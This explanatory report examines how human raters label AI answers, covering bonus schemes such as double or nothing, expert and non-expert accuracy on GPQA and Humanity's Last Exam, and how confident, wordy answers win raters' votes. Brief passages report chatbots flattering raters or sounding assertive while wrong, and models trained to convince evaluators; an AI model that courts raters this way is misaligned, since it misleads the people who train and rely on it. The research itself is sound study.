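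Raters don't do these sums between tasks, and the model leaves out professional pride, which many of the survey's workers expressed. It's most useful for identifying which changes would help. Since *p* is what the rater *believes*, someone who wrongly feels 90% sure of answer A will submit it even if one answer in five is audited, because the expected penalty is only $2. Stiffer penalties therefore discourage people who know they are guessing much more than people who are confidently wrong.

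### Paying raters to agree

In the model, an audit can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. But if the auditor is just another rater, the loss falls on whoever disagrees with the auditor. A company could also reward agreement directly by paying a bonus for each label that matches another rater's. This is cheap because nobody has to know the correct answer. It works fairly well when most raters do know it, because the correct answer is then the best guess at what the other rater will say.

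It fails on the acid question. In the invented group of 100 raters, all 20 chemists choose B, while 70% of the 80 others choose A. A chemist's label is compared with that of one of the other 99 raters, picked at random. Of those 99, 19 chemists and 24 non-chemists choose B, and 56 non-chemists choose A. The chemist would therefore earn the bonus about 57% of the time by choosing A, but only 43% of the time by choosing B. A chemist who wants the money should choose the answer they know to be wrong. If the other chemists work this out and switch to A, only 24 of the 99 choose B, and a chemist who still answers honestly would earn the bonus about 24% of the time.

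Requiring raters to discuss an answer and agree on a score is better in one way, because the chemist can explain what a weak acid is. But the chemist may give in if the other rater is more forceful or if both have a target to meet. The company would then see two raters agree on the wrong answer, without the disagreement that might have prompted it to ask an expert.

Economists have tried to fix schemes that pay raters for agreeing with each other, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point to several contracts that compare workers' labels. One idea from this field is to subtract the rate at which two raters agree on *unrelated* questions. Two people who always click the left-hand answer then gain nothing, because they agree just as often on unrelated questions as on the same one. But two people who always choose the longer answer still collect the bonus. The longer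 answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so they agree more often on the same question than on unrelated ones.

### Double or nothing

A company that knows the correct answers to some questions can discourage guessing with the payment scheme in *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), under which raters do best by answering when they are sure enough and skipping otherwise. Shah and Zhou designed it for crowdsourced tasks with one correct answer, such as recognising a bridge in a photograph. Workers on these tasks usually earn more by answering more, so they have a reason to answer questions they are unsure of.

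The company mixes in a number *G* of gold questions, whose answers it already knows, without revealing which they are. It also chooses a threshold *T*, the confidence above which it wants an answer. Each gold question then gives the rater a multiplier:

- 0 for a wrong answer
- 1 for a skip
- 1/T for a right answer

The bonus is a starting amount times all the multipliers. If the largest possible bonus is *M*, the starting amount is M × Tᴳ, so a rater who gets every gold question right receives *M*.

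To see why this works, consider one gold question and call the bonus from all the others *b*. If the rater skips, the bonus stays at *b*. If the rater answers with confidence *p*, there is a chance *p* that the bonus grows to *b*/*T* and a chance 1 − *p* that it vanishes. The expected bonus is

p × b/T + (1 − p) × 0 = (p/T) × b

This is more than *b* only when *p* is greater than *T*. The amount already at stake cancels out, so the same rule applies to every question, regardless of what the rater did on the others. The rater also earns the most on average by choosing the answer that seems most likely to be right, since the expected bonus rises with *p*. Any question might be gold, so the rater should treat every question as if it were.

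Shah and Zhou give an example with a threshold of one half, three gold questions and a top bonus of 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × (1/2)³ = 10 cents. Each right answer doubles it, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Suppose a rater is certain of having two right and is considering the third. Skipping keeps the bonus at 40 cents. Answering pays 0.6 × 80 = 48 cents on average if the rater is 60% confident, but only 32 cents if the rater is 40% confident.

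This example wouldn't work for comparing two chatbot answers. With only two options, the one a rater favors has at least a one-half chance of being right in the rater's view, so nobody would gain by skipping. *T* therefore has to be above one half. At *T* = 2/3, each right answer increases the bonus by 50%, and a rater with no idea does better to skip.

Shah and Zhou proved that double or nothing, where one mistake loses everything, is the only payment rule that meets a condition they call "no free lunch" and also makes workers answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below. The condition requires that a worker who attempts some of the gold questions and gets all of those wrong receive only the minimum payment. This sounds much more lenient than double or nothing, but no milder rule satisfies both requirements.

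The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly *T*. Such a worker has to be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happened on the other gold questions:

T × (bonus if right) + (1 − T) × (bonus if wrong) = bonus if skipped

If a worker has one wrong answer and has skipped the other gold questions, no free lunch sets the bonus at zero. If the worker had answered one of the skipped questions instead, the right-hand side of the equation would still be zero. Since a bonus can't be negative, both bonuses on the left must also be zero. The same step works for each remaining skipped question, so one wrong answer makes the bonus zero no matter how many others are right. For a worker with no wrong answers, the middle term of the equation is therefore zero, so answering a question correctly instead of skipping it multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*.

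A company can penalize wrong answers less harshly if it gives up the condition. It could add up separate rewards for the gold questions, paying a full share for a right answer, a fraction *T* of a share for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Raters would still earn the most on average by skipping questions when their confidence is below *T*. But someone who picked randomly between two options would earn half the maximum on average, however many gold questions there were. Under double or nothing with three gold questions, the same person would average an eighth of the maximum.

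Shah and Zhou also looked at a stricter condition, under which a worker with no right answers on the gold questions gets no bonus, even if the worker skipped them all. In any realistic labelling job, no payment rule can meet this condition and still produce honest skips, because if skipping everything earns nothing, a rater who knows none of the answers loses nothing by guessing. A company that wants raters to admit ignorance therefore has to pay them something for skipping, unlike in a job where raters earn only from the tasks they complete.

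### Trying it on Mechanical Turk

Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou ran nine tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, textures and former heads of government, and transcribed number plates, blurry text and audio clips. Each task had three versions, with 35 workers per version. One version paid a fixed bonus for every correct answer to a gold question and had no skip button. Another paid bonuses on a double-or-nothing basis and had an "I'm not sure" option. The third also asked workers how sure they were.

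In the bridge task, for instance, workers saw 21 photographs, three of them gold. The ordinary version paid 5 cents for each correct gold answer. The skipping version started at 5.9 cents and added 50% for each correct gold answer, so a worker should answer only when more than two-thirds confident. In the third version, an "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if right and by 0 if wrong, while a "moderately sure" answer multiplied it by 1.4 if right and by 0.5 if wrong. Under this version, a worker should skip below about 56% confidence, choose "moderately sure" from there to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that.

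Workers who could skip questions under the new payment made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted. This isn't surprising, since they left out the hard ones. Improvement in the final labels is a more useful test. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of three to eleven workers and took the majority answer to each question. The skipping version usually had a lower error rate than the ordinary one, in many cases by half or more, and its total cost was about the same or lower.

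The dog breed and flag tasks are the closest match to the acid question, because a worker who doesn't know a breed can't work it out by trying harder. But the ordinary version lacked both the skip button and the threat of losing the whole bonus, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplication rule. A skip button with a stern warning might have done nearly as well. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect people to fully understand the scheme in a few minutes, with only a few cents at stake, and they doubted that moderate changes to the amounts would have made much difference.

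### Where the scheme would struggle

Double or nothing depends on gold questions, which have known answers. The acid question is a good candidate, since a chemist can settle it once and the company can then use it to check thousands of raters. A question about which explanation is friendlier has no such answer. The gold questions also need to cover the range of subjects the company asks about. If they all concern grammar and holiday plans, a rater who notices the pattern can safely guess about acids.

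Like an audit, the payment does little about raters who are confidently wrong. Those who lose a bonus on a gold question might learn to be more careful, but only if the company explains why they lost it. Shah and Zhou ask for a few broad confidence levels rather than a percentage because they accept that people have only a rough idea of how confident they are. Broad levels allow for that imprecision, but a consistently overconfident rater will still choose one that is too high.

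The derivation assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. Suppose instead that a rater values money by its square root, a common way to model caution about risk, so that 80 cents feels only about 1.4 times as good as 40. With 40 cents already secured in the example above, this rater would want more than 71% confidence, rather than 50%, before risking it, and the company would lose answers it wanted.

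Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the company knows how workers value money. In the square-root case, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each right answer, which brings the threshold back to one half. But raters differ in how cautious they are, and a company can't easily find out how cautious each one is. Shah and Zhou think it's fair to assume that crowd workers go by their average pay, because they do tens or hundreds of tasks a day for small sums and their luck evens out. That's convincing when the stake is a few dimes, but less so when the bonus is a large part of someone's weekly income. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

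### Bonuses designed for preference labels

More recent work has tried to adapt bonuses to preference labels, where people can reasonably disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a base wage plus a fixed bonus for raters who pass a test on gold questions. Their mathematical analysis suggests that good gold questions have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary questions. In paid experiments on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people what to click.

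The acid question meets both criteria if a chemist supplies the answer. But Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help select the gold questions. If earlier raters had preferred answers like A, the reward model could favor A with high confidence. The acid question might then enter the test with the wrong answer marked as correct, and chemists who answered correctly would lose their bonus.

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by much of the same team, compares raters with their own earlier choices, so it doesn't need a correct answer. To study how the company should turn the results into pay, Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each leaves the company from the ideal case in which it could observe quality directly. As the number *n* of checked labels grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for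 the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n for the steady one. Going from 10 checks to 1,000 would cut the first by a factor of about 17 and the second by 100. Constants also matter, especially with few checks, but the result favours the steady bonus when a company can check a lot of work. The steady bonus would also be easier on raters, who could lose the whole of an all-or-nothing bonus over one question.

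Both projects model a careless rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin, and design pay to encourage more care. Liu and colleagues mention lack of expertise as another cause of bad labels, but their coin-flip model doesn't represent it well. A consistency bonus would reward a diligent rater who chooses A every time.

### Higher pay or clearer instructions

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested a bonus and better instructions side by side in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They asked 307 people on Prolific whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Another got specific rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A third got the same rules without the 2-centimetre limit or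 the handrail requirement. About half of each group could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Full rules and bonus | 86.7% |

Full rules improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points over the vague standard, while the bonus added about 2. The bonus increased the time people spent on each image from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds, so they were apparently trying harder. But its effect on accuracy was statistically significant only among people with the full rules, plausibly because the others didn't know what to look for. People can't work out from a photograph alone that a ramp without a handrail counts as a barrier, however long they look. Similarly,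 a rater who doesn't know that acetic acid is weak won't learn it from being offered a bonus, though the bonus might persuade them to look it up if they had the time.

The comparison makes the rules look somewhat more helpful than they were, because Laux and colleagues used those same rules to decide which answers were correct. They reply that they based the rules on German building codes and that people given the rules still made mistakes. The study also set no time limit on each image. It tested a bonus for accuracy, not a higher basic wage, so it can't show whether paying raters $30 an hour instead of $15 would improve their labels, for example by attracting people who know more.

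Rules are also much easier to write for entrances than for technical questions. Three sentences covered all 100 photographs, but a rule that helped with the acid question would have to mention weak acids, and it would be no use if the next question were about tax. Laux and colleagues note that looser standards can suit experts better because they let experts use knowledge the rules don't contain. A chemist doesn't need a rule about acetic acid, but does need enough time to read both answers and a scoring system that doesn't penalise the right choice.

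## How accurately people judge technical answers

In the hypothetical panels above, everyone who knew chemistry chose answer B and most other people chose A. In practice, specialists sometimes make mistakes and outsiders can look things up. The best-known measurement of both comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

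Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. According to LabIndex, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, specialists with PhD-level training in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour spent on each question.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* points out that these outsiders were PhD candidates in other subjects. They also had incentives to do well. They resemble Google's "super raters", whose degrees could be in any subject, but the outsiders had far more time than the three minutes allowed for some Bard tasks. With only general research skills, they scored just nine percentage points above guessing.

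The gap is partly by design. GPQA was designed to contain "Google-proof" questions, which skilled outsiders couldn't solve by searching. The acid question would not have qualified, because a search turns up the method in minutes. GPQA therefore shows how large the gap can get on very hard questions, but it probably exaggerates it for ordinary ones.

It also measures how well people *answer* questions, while a rater compares answers that already exist. A rough conversion is possible if we assume that people either know the answer or guess. If a share *k* of the outsiders' answers came from knowledge and the rest from guessing among four options, then

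k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.34, so k = 0.12

Now give the same people one right and one wrong answer to each question. They choose correctly when they know, and half the time when they don't:

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56

The same calculation for specialists, starting from 65%, gives about 77%. So on questions this hard, a non-specialist's label would be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and about one in four specialist labels would be wrong.

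These estimates could be too high or too low. Judging may be easier than answering when the written answer contains a slip that the rater can spot without being able to solve the problem, and harder when the answer is persuasive but wrong, like answer A. Some evidence suggests that comparing answers isn't always easier than checking them one at a time. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 1,001 science questions and answers from Reddit in which experts had marked the errors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors without raising false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.67 when it checked one answer at a time and 0.53 when it compared two side by side. Whether people show the same drop is an open question.

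AI systems have since overtaken the human scores. On Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, specialists got 81.3% right and the best models get 94.3%, according to LabIndex. Models have little room left to improve, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the questions are invalid. If specialists and models made mistakes independently, the model would be right in about four out of five cases where only one of them was right.

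### Finding mistakes in mathematics and code

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) came closer to testing judgment itself in *Multimodal RewardBench*. At Meta, they were building a test for AI judges from questions that combine text and images, and they needed reliable human labels. They recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects through the data company Surge AI, at $250 an hour, more than ten times what GlobalLogic's raters earn.

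For mathematics, the researchers collected AI solutions that ended in the correct answer and asked three experts whether the reasoning was also sound. By majority vote, the experts rejected 40% of these solutions, the same share as for the college subjects. A rater who checked only the final answer would have passed them all. But nobody had planted or counted the flaws beforehand, so the result doesn't show how many the experts missed or how many of their objections were mistaken.

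The experts also disagreed with each other. In early trials, all three gave the same verdict on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. Yasunaga and colleagues noticed that some experts were flagging points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. Unanimous verdicts then rose to 75%. When the task was to say which of two responses was better, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

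Agreement isn't accuracy, though the two are connected. Suppose each of the three experts is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. They are unanimous when all are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability

q³ + (1 − q)³

For this to equal 0.61, *q* must be about 0.85, and for it to equal 0.75, *q* must be about 0.91. This would mean that better instructions removed more than a third of individual errors. But the experts may also have learned to overlook the same small mistakes, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

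Researchers often avoid asking people to judge code. Yasunaga and colleagues used existing examples of correct and incorrect Python, and checked typesetting code by comparing the page it produced with the intended one. This is sensible because running a program reveals many failures that a reader would miss, but it doesn't measure how many bugs a person would find by reading. An experiment on models trained to convince human evaluators did have people judge programs, but it belongs with the discussion of reward models.

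### What crowds prefer and what is correct

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. Most voters are presumably not specialists in what they ask about, so it would be useful to know how often they vote for the correct answer in each subject. The Preference Proxy Evaluations data show this only indirectly, though they are sometimes taken as direct evidence.

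In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) first tested how often various reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, using questions whose answers a program can check. They then trained nine versions of the same small chatbot, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on these and a few comparison models. The data can be used to test whether reward models that score correct answers higher in a subject also produce chatbots that people like, but people never voted on answers that the researchers had already checked.

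The correlations below are calculated from the scores that Frick and colleagues published. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Questions | How often the nine reward models preferred the correct answer | Correlation with later crowd preference |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63–79% | about 0.75 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54–77% | about 0.5 |
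| Python programming (MBPP-Plus) | 44–74% | about 0.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54–64% | about 0.15 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 53–59% | about 0.15 |

The table is too weak to show that crowds notice correctness in mathematics but not in graduate science. Following instructions has the same low correlation as GPQA, although anyone can see whether a reply has the three paragraphs they asked for. The reward models also differed by only six points on GPQA, so the crowd had hardly any variation to respond to. With nine chatbots, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the correlation for mathematics is that high.

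*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the team's summary of the project, includes results for a deliberately naive scorer that judges answers by length alone. On hard prompts, it agreed with about 60% of visitors' votes, excluding ties. On questions with checkable answers, it picked the correct one 50% of the time in mathematics, 48% in graduate science and only 31% in programming. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the votes compared different chatbots while each checkable pair came from a single chatbot. Still, length helped to predict votes but was useless or worse as a guide to correctness. Frick and colleagues write that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align".

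Other work looks much more favourable to human raters. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot on 160 standard tests and in conversations judged by more than 2,000 people. Scores on most of the tests correlated strongly with the human judgments. *Correct Looks Better* reports a similar result for AI judges. Ranking models by pairwise comparisons gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

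These findings concern the ranking of whole models, which can be right even when single labels are almost worthless. Suppose chatbot X answers 80% of questions correctly and chatbot Y 60%, with independent mistakes. X alone is right on 32% of questions and Y alone on 12%. On the remaining 56% they are both right or both wrong, and raters split evenly. Now suppose that when only one chatbot is right, raters pick it just 55% of the time. X's share of the votes is

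0.32 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.45 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.51

Over 10,000 votes, a 51% share would very probably put X first, which is the correct ranking, even though 45% of the labels on questions that only one chatbot got right would favour the wrong answer. A company choosing which of two models to release could accept that, but so many errors would make training a reward model much harder, because it learns from the individual labels.

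### Experts and non-experts on the same material

The cleanest test would give the same technical answers to specialists and generalists and check both groups' judgments against the truth. Recent studies come close, but they use other kinds of material or measure only whether people agree.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts, careful non-experts, crowd workers and AI models all classified the same 20 texts, ten chosen because AI models largely agreed on them and ten because they didn't. On the first ten, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, and the careful non-experts did about as well. On the second ten, the experts' agreement fell to 60%, and the careful non-experts' fell similarly. Crowd workers had fairly low agreement throughout. For this kind of work, attention seems to have mattered more than expertise. But the annotators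 worked from a written codebook, which supplied much of what they needed to know.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy study, found less agreement. A non-expert and a professional annotation team read the same abstracts and judged, for 90 items, whether later research had "substantially resolved" a question. Their labels matched little more often than chance would produce. Two leading AI models gave identical labels on 67 of the 90 items, and their agreement beyond chance was three times that between the non-expert and the team. The non-expert's labels were the outlier, which the researchers attributed partly to how sceptically a reader interprets "resolved", a word their instructions hadn't defined precisely. The study had only one non-expert, who was also an author of one of the systems under test, so it is weak evidence about non-experts in general.

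How a company identifies experts also matters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language did no better than those who hadn't (68.5% correct versus 69.0%). Students whom the researchers had recruited locally for their expertise got 80.8% right, even though English wasn't their first language. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform's label, "English language", didn't make clear that they meant linguistics. The local students may also have been more attentive. The label "chemistry" on a rater's profile could be as vague as "English language".

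### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

One apparent solution is to give specialists questions from their own field. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried something like this in *ExpertQA* with 484 people across 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field. The experts wrote questions drawn from their work, then checked AI answers sentence by sentence, marking each sentence as definitely correct, probably correct, unsure, likely incorrect or definitely incorrect.

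The experts called just over half of the sentences definitely correct and many others only probably correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it's hard to judge facts confidently in a short time. When the researchers relabelled a sample from medicine and engineering, the two fields they knew best, they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most kinds of label. So the experts were reasonably reliable, and they reported their doubts when the form let them. A preference label leaves out those doubts because it records only which answer was preferred.

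Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, set a harder task and got a worse result. They studied "deep research" reports, which an AI system writes after searching and combining many sources. Checking a single sentence can take hours, because the evidence may be spread over several papers. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, who had each published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in their field. Each specialist proposed six research questions and chose, from the six resulting reports, the three they felt most confident judging.

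A quarter of the sentences the specialists received were hidden checks with known answers. To make most of these, the researchers put a realistic error into a genuine sentence, for example by attaching the wrong citation, reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The rest were narrow claims that their cited source did support. The specialists knew about the hidden checks and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Afterwards, the researchers revealed which sentences were checks, and the specialists confirmed that the checks were fair.

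Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the checks right, despite reporting high confidence. The final test set had 143 checks, of which 120 contained a planted error, so someone who marked every sentence as unsupported would have got 84% right if any verdict short of "supported" counted. Scored that way, the specialists made 56 mistakes. Only 23 checks were sound, so they must have missed at least 33 planted errors. About 27% of the ordinary sentences were unsupported, so marking all of those as unsupported would have been wrong most of the time. The 60.8% is best read as a sign of how easily qualified readers miss subtle errors, not as specialists' accuracy on everything they see.

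Huang and colleagues then had the specialists return to the same sentences in three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent gave a verdict with evidence, and when the verdict differed from the current label, the specialist decided which was better supported. The agents improved with each round. Accuracy on the hidden checks rose to about 80%, then 85%, and finally 90.9%.

The first audit shows why this worked. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the checks, so the specialist and agent together did better than either alone. The specialist changed their mind about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answer about 83% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong. But in the 11% of cases where both were wrong, all the errors went undetected.

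The improvement can't be credited to auditing alone. The specialists also got a second, third and fourth look, with new evidence and better AI help each time, and no comparison group looked again without help. Still, the same specialists, with the same credentials, went from 61% to 91% accuracy when their working conditions changed. The audits took less expert time than the initial labelling, which accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

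### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI. Nearly 1,000 experts from around the world contributed to it, according to the University of Sydney (2026). These specialists wrote answers to questions they had chosen themselves, which should be easier than judging someone else's answers.

In July 2025 the research company FutureHouse audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that didn't involve images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that an AI agent searched the scientific literature and independent experts also reviewed answers. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

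Scale AI, which helped create the exam, ran its own check and found 18% of answers doubtful, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post about the audit. The post also gives a figure of 25% for expert disagreement on a health-focused subset.

Haste partly explains the wrong official answers in "Humanity's Last Exam". The experts who reviewed submissions spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The selection method made the problem worse because the organisers wanted questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly appears wrong whenever the official answer is mistaken.

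A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts submit 100 questions and five have a wrong official answer. Models solve 90% of the 95 sound questions, so the organisers keep only 9.5 of those on average. They keep all five faulty ones, because no model gives the wrong answer listed in the key. About a third of the finished exam is then faulty, even though the experts were right 95% of the time. The error rate in Humanity's Last Exam therefore shows the risk of collecting cases where models and experts disagree and assuming that the experts are right. It is not an estimate of how often experts err.

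Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, AI cross-checks and a final expert decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults in the revised questions were in the wording, formatting or explanation, so they shouldn't all be counted as wrong answers. Among the questions that didn't pass unchanged, 38% of the official answers in biology and medicine were invalid, as were 37% in mathematics. In physics and engineering, the reviewers mostly couldn't decide.

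One of the corrected computer science questions was about a method for speeding up language models. A "draft" model proposes each word, and a "target" model accepts it with a probability equal to the target's probability for that word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The question asked how often the target would accept if both were the same model. The ratio is then exactly 1, so it always accepts. The official answer was "less than 1", because the calculations run slightly differently on real hardware. Whoever wrote that answer knew a true detail about computer chips but applied it to a question about theory, and a generalist would have had little chance of catching the error.

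When Zhai and colleagues retested leading models on questions with corrected wording or answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 14% to 52%. Models had evidently been having good answers marked wrong. This gain may be somewhat overstated, though, because AI models helped find the errors and propose corrections.

### What non-specialists can judge

Generalist labels are still useful, because many of the things companies want to know about an answer have little to do with whether it is technically correct. A person who has never studied chemistry can tell whether a reply is in French, keeps to 200 words, answers the question asked or explains its terms. They may also be a better judge than a chemist of whether an explanation is clear to a beginner, because the chemist no longer notices what needs explaining.

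In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, based on more than 100,000 comparisons of AI models up to June 2026, people favoured substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. Prolific has an interest in this result because it recruits people for such studies, and it adds that the pooled votes could still teach a model to flatter. "Substance" here also means what looked substantial to the voter, as Answer A's page of algebra would have.

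Non-specialists can also help judge whether technical answers are true if the task is changed. For example, Huang and colleagues say that making the hidden checks in DeepFact took minimal subject expertise, because the people making them only had to confirm that an alteration had introduced an error or that a cited source contained a particular statistic. People given the right document could therefore produce an answer key on which specialists, searching the literature themselves, scored 60.8%.

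Time and sources help raters most when the answer is easy to find and they know what to look for. GPQA's non-specialist raters had plenty of time and sources but still did badly on its "Google-proof" questions. The answer to the acid question is much easier to find, provided that the rater has a reason to search for it.

Raters who are given a reference answer don't even need to search for one. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering, paid €16 an hour, marked AI solutions to mathematics problems with the correct answers in front of them. Their verdicts matched those of GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, on 91% to 95% of solutions, depending on the problem set. The study had no group without reference answers, so it can't show how much they helped, and the students and the AI could have made some of the same mistakes. But the answers made the task much simpler.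 A rater who knows no chemistry can reject answer A in seconds if the reference pH is 2.9, or answer B if it is 1.0.

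## Why confident answers win when raters cannot check them

Most raters have no reference pH to check the two answers against. A rater who knows no chemistry still has to choose, so they judge by how sure each answer sounds, how much work it shows and whether it fits what they already believe. This works fairly well with people, because a colleague who explains acids in detail and without hesitation has usually studied them. It works less well with chatbots, which write fluently even on subjects they get wrong.

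### What an outsider sees in the acid answers

Tone favours answer A, since B's qualifications can look like doubt to someone who isn't a chemist. Length and detail favour A too, because a page of algebra looks like more work than a short calculation.

Technical vocabulary could help B, since "dissociation constant" sounds like an expert's term. Neither answer cites a source, but a link to a chemistry website would probably help either one, since even dead links appealed to Anthropic's workers in 2022.

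Some raters remember from school only the shortcut for strong acids, which A uses, and they may be more likely to choose A than raters who remember nothing. The user may also have written "I got 1.0, is that right?", in which case A confirms the user's answer and B contradicts it.

These cues don't all favour the wrong answer, and a rater could pick B for bad reasons. Researchers have to vary the cues separately to find out which ones matter.

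### Tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of chatbot answers without telling the raters. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the models to write some answers cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They also requested some answers in simple language and some in complex language. Crowd workers on Prolific then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, among other faults. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

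| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although those answers contained the most. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught only about one in eleven errors in the assertive answers, compared with one in five in the ordinary answers and just over half in the cautious ones.

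The researchers' own figures are rough. The sample of 300 answers covered five styles, with about 60 answers for each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Hosking and colleagues checked the sample themselves, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

The crowd workers were instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. The experiment therefore measures what people notice at an ordinary working pace, which is probably less than they could find with more time.

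Complex language had little effect on the workers' error marks. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, so a rater who trusted technical vocabulary would have done slightly better than one who distrusted it. Assertiveness and complexity both correlated with higher scores for overall quality, at 0.68 and 0.53 respectively. The correlations don't establish whether a confident tone raises the score or whether good answers sound more confident.

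A preference label is closer to an overall score than to a list of errors, so the effect of errors on that score matters. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, one group of workers marked errors and another gave a single score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its details. The same habit would help A in the acid question, since a rater who liked its layout might think better of its chemistry.

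Longer answers also scored higher, up to the point where they became repetitive. None of this work used hard technical questions, but Hosking and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study of programming questions by Samia Kabir and others. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They seem to have liked its wordy, chatty style.

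### Hedged answers in preference data

If raters dislike doubt, the labels that companies train on should show it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure, maybe". They expected people to like expressions of certainty.

The researchers found no preference for expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). When the researchers compared the types of answer directly, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers that expressed certainty.

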